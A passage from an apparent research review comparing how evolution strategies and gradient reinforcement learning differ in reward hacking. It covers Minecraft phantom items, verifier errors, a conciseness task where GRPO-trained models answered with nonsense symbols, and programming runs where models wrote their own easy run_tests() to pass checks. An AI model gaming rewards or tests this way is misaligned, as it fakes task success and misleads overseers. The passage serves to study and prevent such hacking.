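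The game's recipe book had a glitch. If the player clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the crafting grid filled up, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The player could not use it, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent that started from the general imitation network learned to collect rewards for these items. Without a real crafting table, it could not make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools in the game.

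The researchers also started training from a network that specialized in the first few minutes of human play, when people routinely gather wood and make tables and tools. This agent did not exploit the glitch, which the researchers attributed to its stronger existing tendency to craft items properly. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent that often reaches the later rewards has a reason to avoid phantom items, because they bring a small immediate reward but block the larger ones.

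A different starting network therefore changed the outcome. The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, and Dharna and colleagues don't report the number of runs for either version. The explanation doesn't depend on policy gradients, so an evolutionary search might also find phantom items first if it started from the general network, and might avoid them if it started from the specialized one.

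Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) attempted a much larger comparison in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They analysed 15,247 episodes from five reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 environments. Experts labelled 2,156 of them. For the other 13,091, the researchers counted an episode as reward hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and report the detectors' accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes. In those, 78.4% of the flagged episodes were real cases, and the detectors caught 81.7% of all cases.

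This study cannot show how much the five algorithms differ. One detector flags exceptionally high scores and another flags unusual sequences of actions, so an algorithm that plays better or explores more could look more prone to hacking. There are also too few episodes. A full set of ten random seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment would require 750 runs with about 20 episodes each, far too few to follow an agent through training on an Atari game. None of the five algorithms was evolutionary, so even a reliable ranking would not compare evolved agents with gradient-trained ones.

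### Differences of setup as an explanation

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) describe a learned policy as a product of the algorithm and the environment, and point out that researchers have paid far more attention to the algorithm. They study choices such as the agent's starting position, the structure of the reward, the limits on joint forces and the rule for ending an episode.

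The rule for ending an episode could produce a misleading difference between evolved and gradient-trained agents. Suppose a humanoid walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground, losing reward for wasted energy. Policy gradient methods weight each action by the reward that follows it, so the thrashing counts against the good steps. Dharna and colleagues explain that ending the episode at the fall avoids this and makes methods such as PPO more stable. The same rule prevents the agent from discovering ways to move while lying down. If reinforcement learning researchers end episodes this way more often than evolutionary researchers do, their agents will produce fewer sliding exploits for that reason alone.

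Researchers have also used the rule outside reinforcement learning, when training humanoids with evolution strategies. It does not always work. The walker had to stay upright in its task, but its body could grow so tall that it could reach the exit by falling once. Preventing this exploit required a limit on the body.

Simulator quality explains some of these cases better than others. It accounts for much of the gap in Doom, and the million-point score in Q*bert required a bug in the game. But a perfect simulator would still have allowed the falling towers, which need only ordinary gravity, and the baiting trick in Q*bert, which follows the rules of the game.

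Differences in computing power are easier to remove. Ha reports that a population-based method solved a harder obstacle course with a fixed two-legged body in 40 hours on a 96-core machine, while the policy-gradient method A3C took 48 hours on a 72-core machine. The totals, 3,840 and 3,456 core-hours, are close enough for a fair comparison, although A3C used a different kind of network with a memory. Both methods learned to cross the course, so researchers could add the same loophole for both and count how many runs of each exploited it.

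## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference

Nobody has yet run that count, but the update rules give some idea of what it would show. They suggest that evolution strategies (ES) should pass over some exploits that need very exact weights, which other optimizers would keep, and that reinforcement learning should find some exploits that need just one unusual action, which ES would miss. Both predictions rest on assumptions about what exploits are like, and these assumptions are harder to defend than the mathematics.

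### Exploits that need exact weights

An evolution strategy with noise of fixed size σ maximizes

f_σ(θ) = E( f(θ + σε) )

where f(θ) is the score of a network with weights θ, and E is the average over the noise ε. In effect, f_σ is a blurred copy of f. As *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, it is smooth even where f itself jumps, for example when a test can only pass or fail an answer.

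Suppose a policy has a single weight. Honest behaviour scores 1 over a wide range of values. Somewhere else there is an exploit that scores 10, but only inside a narrow interval, and the values on either side score 0 because a policy that almost performs the exploit does nothing useful. If θ is in the middle of an interval of width w, the average score is

f_σ(θ) = 10 · P( |σε| < w/2 )

where P is the probability that a noisy copy lands inside. Take σ = 0.1. If the interval is 0.02 wide, the noise has to stay within a tenth of a standard deviation, which happens 8% of the time. The exploit then averages about 0.80 and loses to honest behaviour. If the interval is 0.05 wide, 19.7% of the copies land inside, and the exploit wins with an average of about 1.97. The break-even width is about 0.025, a quarter of σ.

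An optimizer that compared single points would choose the exploit in both cases, since the policy at the centre scores 10 either way.

Sensitivity compounds quickly when several weights matter. If the exploit needs two weights to lie in intervals 0.05 wide, the probabilities multiply, the average drops to 0.39, and the exploit is no longer favoured. With ten such weights, each interval would have to be about 0.25 wide for the exploit to match the alternative. The same arithmetic applies to legitimate skills, so an evolution strategy will also pass over good behaviour that needs exact weights.

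The search will not necessarily reach the point with the higher average. ES moves uphill from wherever it is, so if training starts right beside the narrow exploit and far from any honest behaviour, it can settle on the exploit even at an average of 0.80.

Noise can even carry ES to an exploit it would otherwise miss. Suppose that honest behaviour scores 1 at every weight below 0, weights from 0 to 0.1 score 0, and a wide exploit starting at 0.1 scores 10. The slope of f is zero on the honest side. But with σ = 0.1, a few noisy copies of a policy at −0.1 land in the exploit, and their high scores outweigh the zeros of the copies that land in the gap. The expected update points toward the exploit from any honest weight above about −0.18.

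A genetic algorithm doesn't average scores. Suppose it keeps 20 parents from a population of 1,000, and its mutations also have a standard deviation of 0.1. One candidate lands in the 0.02-wide interval and scores 10. About four of its roughly 50 children also land inside. Elitism preserves the original, so there are now about five exploiting parents. Their children include about 20 more exploiters, enough to fill every parent's place in the following generation, so the genetic algorithm adopts an exploit that scores too low on average for ES to adopt.

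If the exploit needs a second weight to be equally exact, only 0.6% of the children inherit it, so a generation of 50 will contain none about 73% of the time. Without elitism, the exploit would then disappear. Elitism preserves it by copying the one candidate that has it unchanged. Lehman and colleagues similarly argue in their paper on ES that evolution tends to favour solutions that tolerate mutation when mutation rates are high and there is no elitism. They cite the 2001 experiment in which digital organisms that tolerated mutations outcompeted those that replicated faster.

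Evolutionary algorithms therefore don't all respond to a narrow exploit in the same way. Even among evolution strategies, the response depends on whether the noise stays fixed. CMA-ES can shrink its noise, and if σ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the interval 0.02 wide averages 3.83, easily the highest score. The algorithm that produced Ha's tall walker and the one that found the tricks in the imitation of Doom both adjusted their noise, so averaging protected them less than it would have protected an ES with fixed noise.

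### A test of robustness to weight noise

Lehman and colleagues checked this reasoning on simple landscapes with two weights. In one, the score rises along a ridge that gradually narrows. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its copies fell off the sides. ES with less noise got further, and a method that measured the slope at a single point reached the end. In another landscape, a band with a score of zero separated the start from a better region. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the band, but the single-point method stopped in front of it.

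In a third landscape, the score is high all around a small hole and zero inside it. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole because most of its copies landed on the high ground around it. Researchers usually keep the network at the centre of these copies, and its own score can be much worse than the average that ES maximized.

They then tested whether the effect holds in a real control problem, making a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks with ES, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, a policy-gradient method closely related to PPO, until all of them scored about 6,000. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and divided the median copy's score by the original's score. A result of 0.5 means the typical copy scores half as much as the original.

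The ES networks withstood the noise much better than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were more fragile even when the researchers tested them with the mutations used in their training, which were only a ninth as large as the ES noise. Larger mutations had made the algorithm's training break down.

The TRPO networks ranked second in robustness, between the two evolutionary methods and ahead of the genetic algorithm, although TRPO adds no noise to the weights. If narrow exploits were the main problem, the genetic algorithm would be the most worrying of the three methods.

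The experiment supports only half of the argument. It shows that ES finds solutions that still perform well when their parameters change slightly. But all 30 networks were good walkers, so it does not show that exploits are more sensitive to such changes than intended solutions are.

### Exploits that need one rare action

Some exploits don't require particular weights, because an agent can trigger them by chance. In Minecraft, for example, an agent only had to close its inventory at the wrong moment to collect a phantom item. Suppose an agent takes some odd action with probability 0.001 at each step, and taking it once triggers a bug that raises the episode's score from 1 to 10. The chance of never taking it in a 1,000-step episode is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A learner that samples its actions will therefore trigger the bug in about 63% of its episodes, even before it has learned anything.

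The average score is then about 6.7. Episodes with the bug score 3.3 above this baseline, and the others score 5.7 below it. Ordinary actions occur in both kinds of episode, so the policy gradient's updates to their probabilities mostly cancel out. The odd action occurs only in the better episodes, so its probability rises. At 0.002 per step, the agent triggers the bug in 86% of episodes, and at 0.005 in more than 99%. Further increases add little reward, so the agent may end up exploiting the bug in practically every episode while behaving normally on 99.5% of its steps.

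This works so well because the exploit pays ten times as much as honest behaviour. Many exploits of automatic tests pay exactly the same, since a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case. Their checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and also to some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and 0 to everything else. The share of hacks among the accepted answers is q. Under exact gradient ascent, q grows when

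(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in weight space that most quickly raise the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the change that turns rejected answers into correct ones also tends to turn correct answers into hacks. They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because the model learns from its own samples, so the more often it already gives an answer, the more that answer contributes to the update.

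In a very simple model with only three possible answers, one of each kind and each with its own adjustable weight, the condition becomes 2q > 1. Hacks grow as a share of the accepted answers only if they already make up more than half of them, so a rare hack's share shrinks. In a neural network the answers share weights, and leakage can make the hacks' share grow even when q is much lower.

The experiments show roughly this. In small one-step tasks, correctness improved throughout when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers. When they began as 30%, correctness first improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. The researchers also trained a small language model with GRPO to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and following a hint in the prompt got those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds, the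 checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, of which 2.2% were correct.

Before GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples in which 30% were hacks and 30% were correct, so it didn't have to discover this hack by chance. The result shows how strongly gradient training can amplify a hack that is already common, but not how often it would find a rare one.

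Whether ES would produce a rare action depends on how its copies choose actions. In Qiu and colleagues' system, every noisy copy of a language model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so an action with a probability of 0.001 occurs only if the noise in the weights makes it the top choice. If the copies sampled their actions instead, they would produce it as often as a policy gradient does. So would best-of-n selection, which draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

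### Two explanations for less hacking under ES

Qiu and colleagues saw less reward hacking under evolution strategies (ES) than under the reinforcement learning method GRPO when they rewarded short answers. They attribute this partly to ES optimizing a whole distribution of solutions. A single hacked solution, they argue, usually has no good solutions near it, so it can't raise the distribution's average reward much.

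Another reason to expect a difference is that the two methods introduce randomness at different times. Evolution strategies (ES) draw noise once, before a copy of the model begins to answer, and that draw determines the entire answer. Reinforcement learning draws again at every token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 chances to stumble on something that games the score. In one experiment, it found a nonsensical symbol that earned a high reward for brevity.

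They also suggest a broader hypothesis, that ES has an advantage because it directly smooths a jagged reward landscape. When a reward depends only on the final answer, tiny changes to the weights can make it jump. Sampling tokens averages over possible answers but does not necessarily smooth the reward as a function of the weights, and the gradient estimates become noisier as answers get longer. They expect larger models and more confident policies to have more jagged landscapes, which would increase the advantage of ES, but they acknowledge that direct evidence for this hypothesis is still missing.

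Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because ES and GRPO differed in both respects. ES was run without random token sampling, but this setting is optional. GRPO has to sample tokens randomly to get different answers to the same prompt.

The weaker of the two claims is that hacked solutions are surrounded by poor ones, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure. Their impact statement also cites the humanoid experiment as evidence that ES is inherently less susceptible to reward hacking, but the experiment did not test this.

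### Arguments for no difference

A broad exploit attracts every optimizer. If the interval in the one-weight example were 0.5 wide, the exploit would average 9.9 under ES, almost its full score. Falling over is probably a broad exploit. The boat that circled the lagoon could probably also have changed course slightly without missing the targets.

Several people raised this objection in a LessWrong discussion of the ES results, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*. One commenter doubted that reward hacks are more brittle than other strategies in general. The difference between a hack and an honest solution depends on what the designer intended, and it has no obvious connection to how sensitive the weights are.

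Moya and colleagues' analysis of verifier errors also supports this doubt. They prove that the complete training record would be the same whether the wrong answers that pass the verifier count as hacks or as correct, so a monitor with access only to this record cannot tell the two cases apart. Their proof concerns reinforcement learning, but the reasoning extends to any optimizer that learns only from the score. If ES avoids hacks, it must do so because they happen to be narrow, and it will avoid narrow legitimate solutions for the same reason.

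Contrary to another objection in the discussion, a single lucky copy can only nudge ES toward an exploit, though it can take over a genetic algorithm. Suppose one of 1,000 copies scores 100 and the rest score 1. Qiu and colleagues rescale each round's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives the lucky copy a value of about 32, whether it scored 100 or a million. At their usual learning rate of σ/2, the update then covers about 1.6% of the distance to that copy. With their population of 30, it covers about 9%. If later copies miss the exploit, nothing pulls the search further toward it.

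A further objection is that ES only estimates a gradient, so it should behave like any other gradient method. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the ES update and an ordinary estimate of the slope become identical as the population grows, provided that both use the same random changes to the weights. This is consistent with the results on simple landscapes, where the slope estimate used tiny changes and ES used large ones. It means that the protection comes from the size of the noise, so a researcher who makes σ very small loses it.

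The noise is very small in language models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model of about four billion weights with both ES and GRPO, using σ = 0.0015 for ES. After the first task, GRPO had moved the model a distance of 1.00 in weight space. The ES noise along any one direction is less than 1/600 of that distance. By the arithmetic of the one-weight example, the noise would cancel the advantage of an exploit worth ten times as much as honest behaviour only if the exploit were less than 0.0004 wide in that direction. An exploit that GRPO reaches with comparatively long steps is unlikely to be so narrow. Averaging over the noise could still eliminate a wider exploit, but only if the exploit were slightly sensitive to a huge number of directions at once.

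### How close exploits lie to honest policies

A region of failure does not always surround an exploit, so weight noise may not be a good defence. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The method starts from a trained network and uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, to find directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on a chosen quantity. It takes a small step in one of these directions, corrects any error, and repeats.

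They applied the method to a small grid game called boat race, which has much the same flaw as CoastRunners. The proxy score gives 3 points whenever the agent enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the true score measures net clockwise progress. An agent can collect the points forever by stepping on and off one tile. The researchers first trained ten policies with PPO on the true score, and all ten followed the track. Then they changed the weights step by step to make each policy's actions as different as possible from the original's while keeping the proxy score about the same. The three policies that ended up most different stopped making progress and instead stepped back and forth at a single arrow.

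An honest policy and an exploit can therefore lie on one continuous path through weight space, with no drop in the proxy score between them. The method deliberately looked for different behaviour, so three out of ten is not an exploit rate. Huang and colleagues stress that ordinary gradient training does not reveal this variety. They didn't measure how far the exploiting region extends to either side of the path, which is what matters for ES.

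The existence of such paths could even count against ES. Hoy and colleagues show that most of its movement is a random walk in directions that hardly affect the score. If every direction were flat, the expected squared distance from the start would be

α² · T · d / N

where α is the learning rate, T the number of updates, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about four billion weights), this predicts a distance of 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO stays almost still in flat directions, so ES seems more likely to drift from an honest policy to an equally rewarded exploit. But the drift amounts to only about 0.0014 in any one direction, and a random walk among four billion directions is unlikely to follow the particular path that a deliberate search would find.

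### Flat solutions without evolution

Some evidence suggests that reward hacks lie in sharper regions of parameter space. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive a connection between a solution's flatness and the reward model's accuracy there. They add a penalty that steers gradient training toward flatter regions. The penalty prevented a language model from hacking the model judging its mathematics, and it improved results in training from human feedback, as rated by a GPT judge.

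*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from image generators. People tended to like images less where the reward landscape was sharper, and training on a flattened version of the reward improved the results. Most of this evidence comes from evaluations by other models, and the human study had only 17 evaluators.

These results make the averaging explanation more believable but weaken its connection with evolution. If flatness protects against hacking, reinforcement learning can have it too. Flatness does not always protect against hacking, though. In one of Moya and colleagues' small tasks, the same kind of penalty made hacks more likely. Hacks became less likely with a correction based on extra checks of whether accepted answers were correct.

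### Predictions that experiments can test

An experiment can change the averaging over weight noise without changing how the agent chooses its actions, or the reverse. The table shows the results to expect if only one of these two factors explains why evolution strategies (ES) hack less.

| Change to the experiment | If averaging over weight noise prevents exploits | If the lack of action sampling prevents exploits |
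|---|---|---|
| Larger σ in ES | Fewer narrow exploits | Little change |
| ES copies sample their actions | Little change | More exploits |
| A penalty on sharp solutions in GRPO | Fewer exploits | Little change |
| Longer episodes | Little change | More exploits under GRPO, little change under ES |

Each comparison also needs a version of the task with the loophole closed, since a larger σ might simply prevent the network from learning anything.

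The easiest test, proposed by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, is to measure the reward around hacked solutions, which requires no new training method. Researchers could take hacking and non-hacking models already trained with GRPO, add increasing amounts of noise to their weights, and compare how quickly their scores fall, much as Lehman and colleagues did with their walkers. If the hacking models' scores fall no faster than the others', averaging cannot explain the advantage of ES.

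The jagged-landscape hypothesis predicts that the gap between ES and GRPO will widen as models grow. The analysis of verifier errors predicts that the starting model will matter a great deal, so a fair comparison has to start both methods from the same model and report how often that model hacks before training.

Switching off elitism in a genetic algorithm would test this. Exploits that need several exact weights should become much rarer, while those that work with many different weights, such as falling over, should remain about as common.

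## Language models trained by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues' conciseness experiment appears to be the only published one that trained a language model with both evolution strategies (ES) and reinforcement learning on the same flawed reward and checked both for hacking. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, sometimes taught the model to answer in short nonsense, and ES did not. But the experiment used one small task and a few runs, and adding a mild penalty stopped GRPO from hacking.

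### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues wanted to see how each method makes a chat model's answers shorter, and with what side effects. They took Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, and scored each answer y by

R = −|length(y) − length(s)|

where s is a short correct answer and length counts characters. Asked for the capital of France, a model that replies "Paris" scores 0, the maximum. "The capital of France is Paris." scores −26. "Tokyo" also scores 0, and so does a row of five hash signs, because the reward never checks whether the answer is right. This is an objective flaw, and the researchers left it in on purpose.

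Training used only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The listed answer to the second is "No", although the premises imply "Yes". A model that answered "Yes" would lose only one character's worth of reward.

In each of 1,000 rounds, ES made 30 noisy copies of the model and had each copy answer both questions, while GRPO drew 30 answers to each question from a single model. Both methods trained on 60,000 answers per run. The researchers tried three noise levels for ES. For GRPO, they trained without a KL penalty and with ten penalty weights between 0.01 and 1. They ran each setting with four random seeds and tested the models on eight new questions, drawing 20 answers to each.

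The table below shows the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85. The researchers rescaled the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The length errors follow from that scale. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method and setting | Reward | Average length error | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 characters | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
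| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 characters | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 characters | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 characters | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 characters | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 characters | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

ES had no penalty for moving away from the original model, yet it reached the highest reward in the table with about half the KL divergence of the closest GRPO result. Its results also varied much less between runs. Qiu and colleagues report a 15.5-fold difference in variability, which compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. The smallest difference between a GRPO setting and an ES setting is a factor of about five.

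They conclude that ES satisfies the reward in a different way from GRPO, which would fit the idea that it passes over narrow exploits.

### What the averages leave out

The averages in the table exclude every model that hacked. A hacked model that answered all eight test questions with a single meaningless symbol would miss the target length by fewer than two characters on average and score 0.999, far above anything in the table. When Qiu and colleagues say that ES matched the reward of GRPO with little or no penalty, they are comparing ES only with the GRPO models that did not hack.

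The rewards for ES cluster near 1, so many of its answers had almost exactly the right length, and ES was not simply too weak to shorten them. A minority of long answers must have lowered the average reward. Both ES settings still had room to improve, and nobody knows whether they would have improved by answering "Paris" more often or by producing output that isn't words.

The task also gives hacking no advantage in reward, because "Paris" already earns the maximum and nonsense can only equal it. Which of the two a learner adopts depends on how easily it finds each and how strongly training reinforces it. Many of the exploits in the case reports, including those of the boat in CoastRunners and Krčah's pole-vaulters, scored higher than doing the task could. An ES run that ignores a shortcut with no reward advantage might still adopt one that increases its reward.

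### How many runs hacked

Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" hacked at the two lowest penalties. They don't give a count, but their table implies that between two and four of the eight runs hacked, assuming that they kept or excluded each run as a whole. Each penalty had four runs. At least one must have hacked, and at least two must not have, because the table reports a standard deviation for the runs that did not hack, which takes at least two runs to calculate.

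The two ES settings in the table also had eight runs in total, all without hacking. If ES and GRPO were equally prone to hacking, the chance that all the hacked runs would be GRPO runs is 23% for two hacked runs, 10% for three and 4% for four. So the evidence that ES hacks less ranges from very weak to moderately good, depending on how many GRPO runs were hacked, which the researchers could easily report. Eight runs are also too few to rule out occasional hacking by ES. If ES hacked in a quarter of its runs, there would be a roughly 10% chance of seeing no hacking in eight.

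GRPO had eight clean runs at penalties of 0.0167 and 0.0464. Its hacking stopped at the next penalty above 0.01 on the researchers' scale, where its reward was only 0.008 below the best ES result, a difference of 16 characters. On this evidence, ES hacks less than GRPO when GRPO has almost no penalty, but not when it has a modest one.

Qiu and colleagues reply that the right penalty probably depends on the task and takes an extensive search to find. This is a fair practical argument for ES, because someone who doesn't know that a reward is flawed has no reason to search for a penalty that prevents hacking. ES would protect them anyway if the result held up elsewhere.

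The penalty results are also noisy. The ten penalties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so one of them was about 0.028. It is not in the table, so it evidently missed the cut-off of 0.85, although the penalties on either side of it passed. The honest runs with no penalty also ended up closer to the original model than the runs with a penalty of 0.0167, the opposite of what a penalty should do. Such reversals are unsurprising when each figure comes from two to four runs.

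### How the researchers recognized hacking

The hacked answers were short and contained nonsensical symbols instead of words. Qiu and colleagues give no rule for classifying answers and do not say who or what classified them. Nonsense is easy to spot, but a model that replied "Tokyo" would exploit the same flaw with an answer that looked normal.

Counting correct replies would have revealed both, and the researchers could have done so because all eight test questions have a listed answer. For this task, however, they report only reward and KL divergence. They treat KL divergence as a proxy for retained ability, saying that it correlates strongly with how well the model answers questions.

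KL divergence from the original model is a poor way to distinguish hacking from other changes. Suppose a trained model always begins its answer with one particular token. If the original model chose that token one time in a million, the change contributes ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the KL divergence at that point. If the original model chose it one time in ten, the contribution is only 2.3. Strange symbols therefore raise the divergence much more than plausible wrong answers do. Legitimate learning also raises it, because a model that used to reply in full sentences has to change a lot to reply in one word.

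The same arithmetic may explain why a small penalty worked so well here. A KL penalty is most effective against behaviour that the original model would almost never produce, and meaningless symbols are an extreme case. It should be much less effective against a shortcut that the original model already takes occasionally.

### Whether more training would make ES hack

In the ES runs, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.0015 and the learning rate in proportion increased the reward by 0.03 and tripled the KL divergence. This hints at what happens under more optimization pressure, but the researchers did not test higher values, and they stopped every run after 1,000 rounds.

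They matched the two methods by number of answers, although ES needs less computation per answer. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) equalized computation by giving ES 32 noisy copies for every eight answers GRPO drew per question. If a similar ratio applies to the conciseness task, ES used about a quarter of GRPO's computation, and equal computation would have allowed it roughly 4,000 rounds.

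GRPO's results also depended on its learning rate. At the two lowest rates Qiu and colleagues tried, GRPO barely shortened the answers, whatever the penalty. It reached rewards above 0.85 only at the highest rate, which is also where the hacking appeared. They therefore compared ES with GRPO at a learning rate high enough for it to work, and they note that such settings often break the model. A different GRPO recipe, such as one with more than two training questions, might have shortened the answers without hacking the reward or breaking the model.

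### Later versions and signs of hacking under ES

The paper first came out in September 2025. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds stronger reinforcement learning baselines and tests on mathematics problems, abstract ARC-AGI puzzles, and small Sudoku grids. In a March 2026 post, the laboratory of Qiu and colleagues presents these additions as evidence that the strengths of ES carry over to harder problems.

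None of the additions tests for hacking. The mathematics reward compares the final answer with a reference answer, which leaves little to exploit, and other groups had trained and released the reinforcement learning models in that comparison. ARC-AGI has a more obvious shortcut, since the model writes a program that could store the outputs of the worked examples. The prompt includes a rule against this and a warning that the program will run on further inputs. ES raised accuracy on these puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%, but neither ARC-AGI nor Sudoku had a reinforcement learning run for comparison.

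The conference slides by Qiu and colleagues list "less tendency to reward hacking" as a general advantage of ES, but the conciseness task is still the only evidence of it from language models.

There seems to be no published replication of that task. The only hint of ES gaming a language model's reward comes from the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, which discusses the first version. According to the post, reinforcement learning typically led to very short responses that did not answer the question, and ES produced "a couple of examples" of this, far fewer than reinforcement learning, whereas Qiu and colleagues report no hacking under ES. The post does not show the responses, so its claim may be a misreading. The post may also use a wider definition of hacking that includes brief replies that miss the question, which researchers looking for nonsense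 symbols would not count.

The same writer suggested trying ES in the environments where OpenAI had studied reward hacking, but researchers following up the ES work have mostly measured other things. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares how many mathematics problems ES-trained and RL-trained models can solve when allowed several attempts. Ba and colleagues found in similar tests that GRPO improves a model's first answer more, while ES gives a bigger improvement in the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers is correct. After training on school-level mathematics, the GRPO models did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

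Ba and colleagues connect this with a loss of variety. In one of their runs, GRPO made the model's word choices much more predictable, while ES changed their predictability only slightly. A learner that quickly narrows its range of answers could get stuck on a meaningless symbol soon after first being rewarded for it, which would fit the conciseness result. But it would get stuck on "Paris" just as firmly if "Paris" came first, and their experiments had no loophole, so they can't show which happens more often.

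### Forgetting and drift

Qiu and colleagues also conclude from the conciseness task that models trained with ES are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails they started with. Two later studies give reasons to doubt this, although neither measures hacking or guardrails.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used ES and GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At checkpoints, they tested it on HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning benchmark not used in training. Under ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

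Hoy and colleagues trained a larger model on four tasks in succession, using either ES or GRPO without its KL penalty. After each task, the ES model's weights were 87 to 107 times as far from the original weights as the GRPO model's were. The ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose slightly. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

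Hoy and colleagues' measurements of KL divergence partly support Qiu and colleagues. After the first task, ES had changed the model's output on that task less than GRPO had (0.21 against 0.38). But ES training also affected other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO. Across three seeds, the average ratio of off-task to on-task change was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, though the ES figure varied widely. Hoy and colleagues conclude that ES does not always have a KL advantage.

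These results don't show that ES hacks more than reinforcement learning does. Both studies based rewards on whether answers were correct, and the researchers neither planted a loophole nor reported finding one. How far the weights move is also weak evidence of hacking, because a tiny change can teach a model to emit one rewarded symbol, while a huge change, such as the random drift of ES, can leave its behaviour almost the same.

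Forgetting can, however, produce the same symptom as hacking. If a reward checks only length, a model that gradually loses its knowledge will still receive full reward for short wrong answers, and the gap between proxy and true score will widen even though the reward never favored errors over correct answers. Such a gap in a long ES run could therefore mean either that wrong answers earned more than right ones or that the model had forgotten. One way to find out would be to train a second model on a reward that also checks correctness, and see whether it still loses abilities that the reward does not cover.

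Researchers disagree about how much ES causes forgetting. Ba and colleagues found that only a small share of ES's larger weight changes affects performance on the trained task, and that models mostly keep their other abilities under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi and colleagues used 200 examples per task, as did Hoy and colleagues. If Ba and colleagues are right, the conciseness task, which has two questions, is a particularly poor guide to what either method does in ordinary training.

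The forgetting study by Abdi and colleagues also casts doubt on how well Qiu and colleagues had tuned their reinforcement learning. On Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported accuracies of 13.9% to 31.0% for their versions of PPO and GRPO, and 37.3% for ES. With the same 1.5-billion-weight model, Abdi and colleagues got 56.4% from GRPO and 53.0% from ES. The two groups measured accuracy slightly differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between their GRPO results. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, the settings or the evaluation method may explain it. If these choices can reverse the ranking of GRPO and ES on Countdown, they could also affect how often models trained with GRPO hack their reward.

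### How much the recipe matters within reinforcement learning

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how much such choices can affect hacking when the optimizer stays the same. They collected 325 GRPO runs with 33 recipes, in which language models of 0.6 billion and four billion weights learned to solve programming problems. They wanted to predict the onset of hacking before starting an expensive run, and defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

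Most of the runs used a loophole in the test procedure. The prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the model's program, but did not show it. A model could write its own version with easy tests and earn full reward if its program passed either those or the real tests. In a second environment, the prompt included a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. The researchers counted a program there as a hack only if it passed every visible example and none of the hidden tests. With rules like these, researchers can count hacks in millions of answers, which they could not do with a description like "nonsensical symbols".

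The training recipe affected how early the same starting model began to hack. Sampling more answers per problem led to an earlier onset, probably because it gave the model more chances to find a rare hack. Putting easy problems first also tended to make the onset earlier. The researchers used their simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training runs, the average onset came 96.6% later under these orderings than under four ordinary ones.

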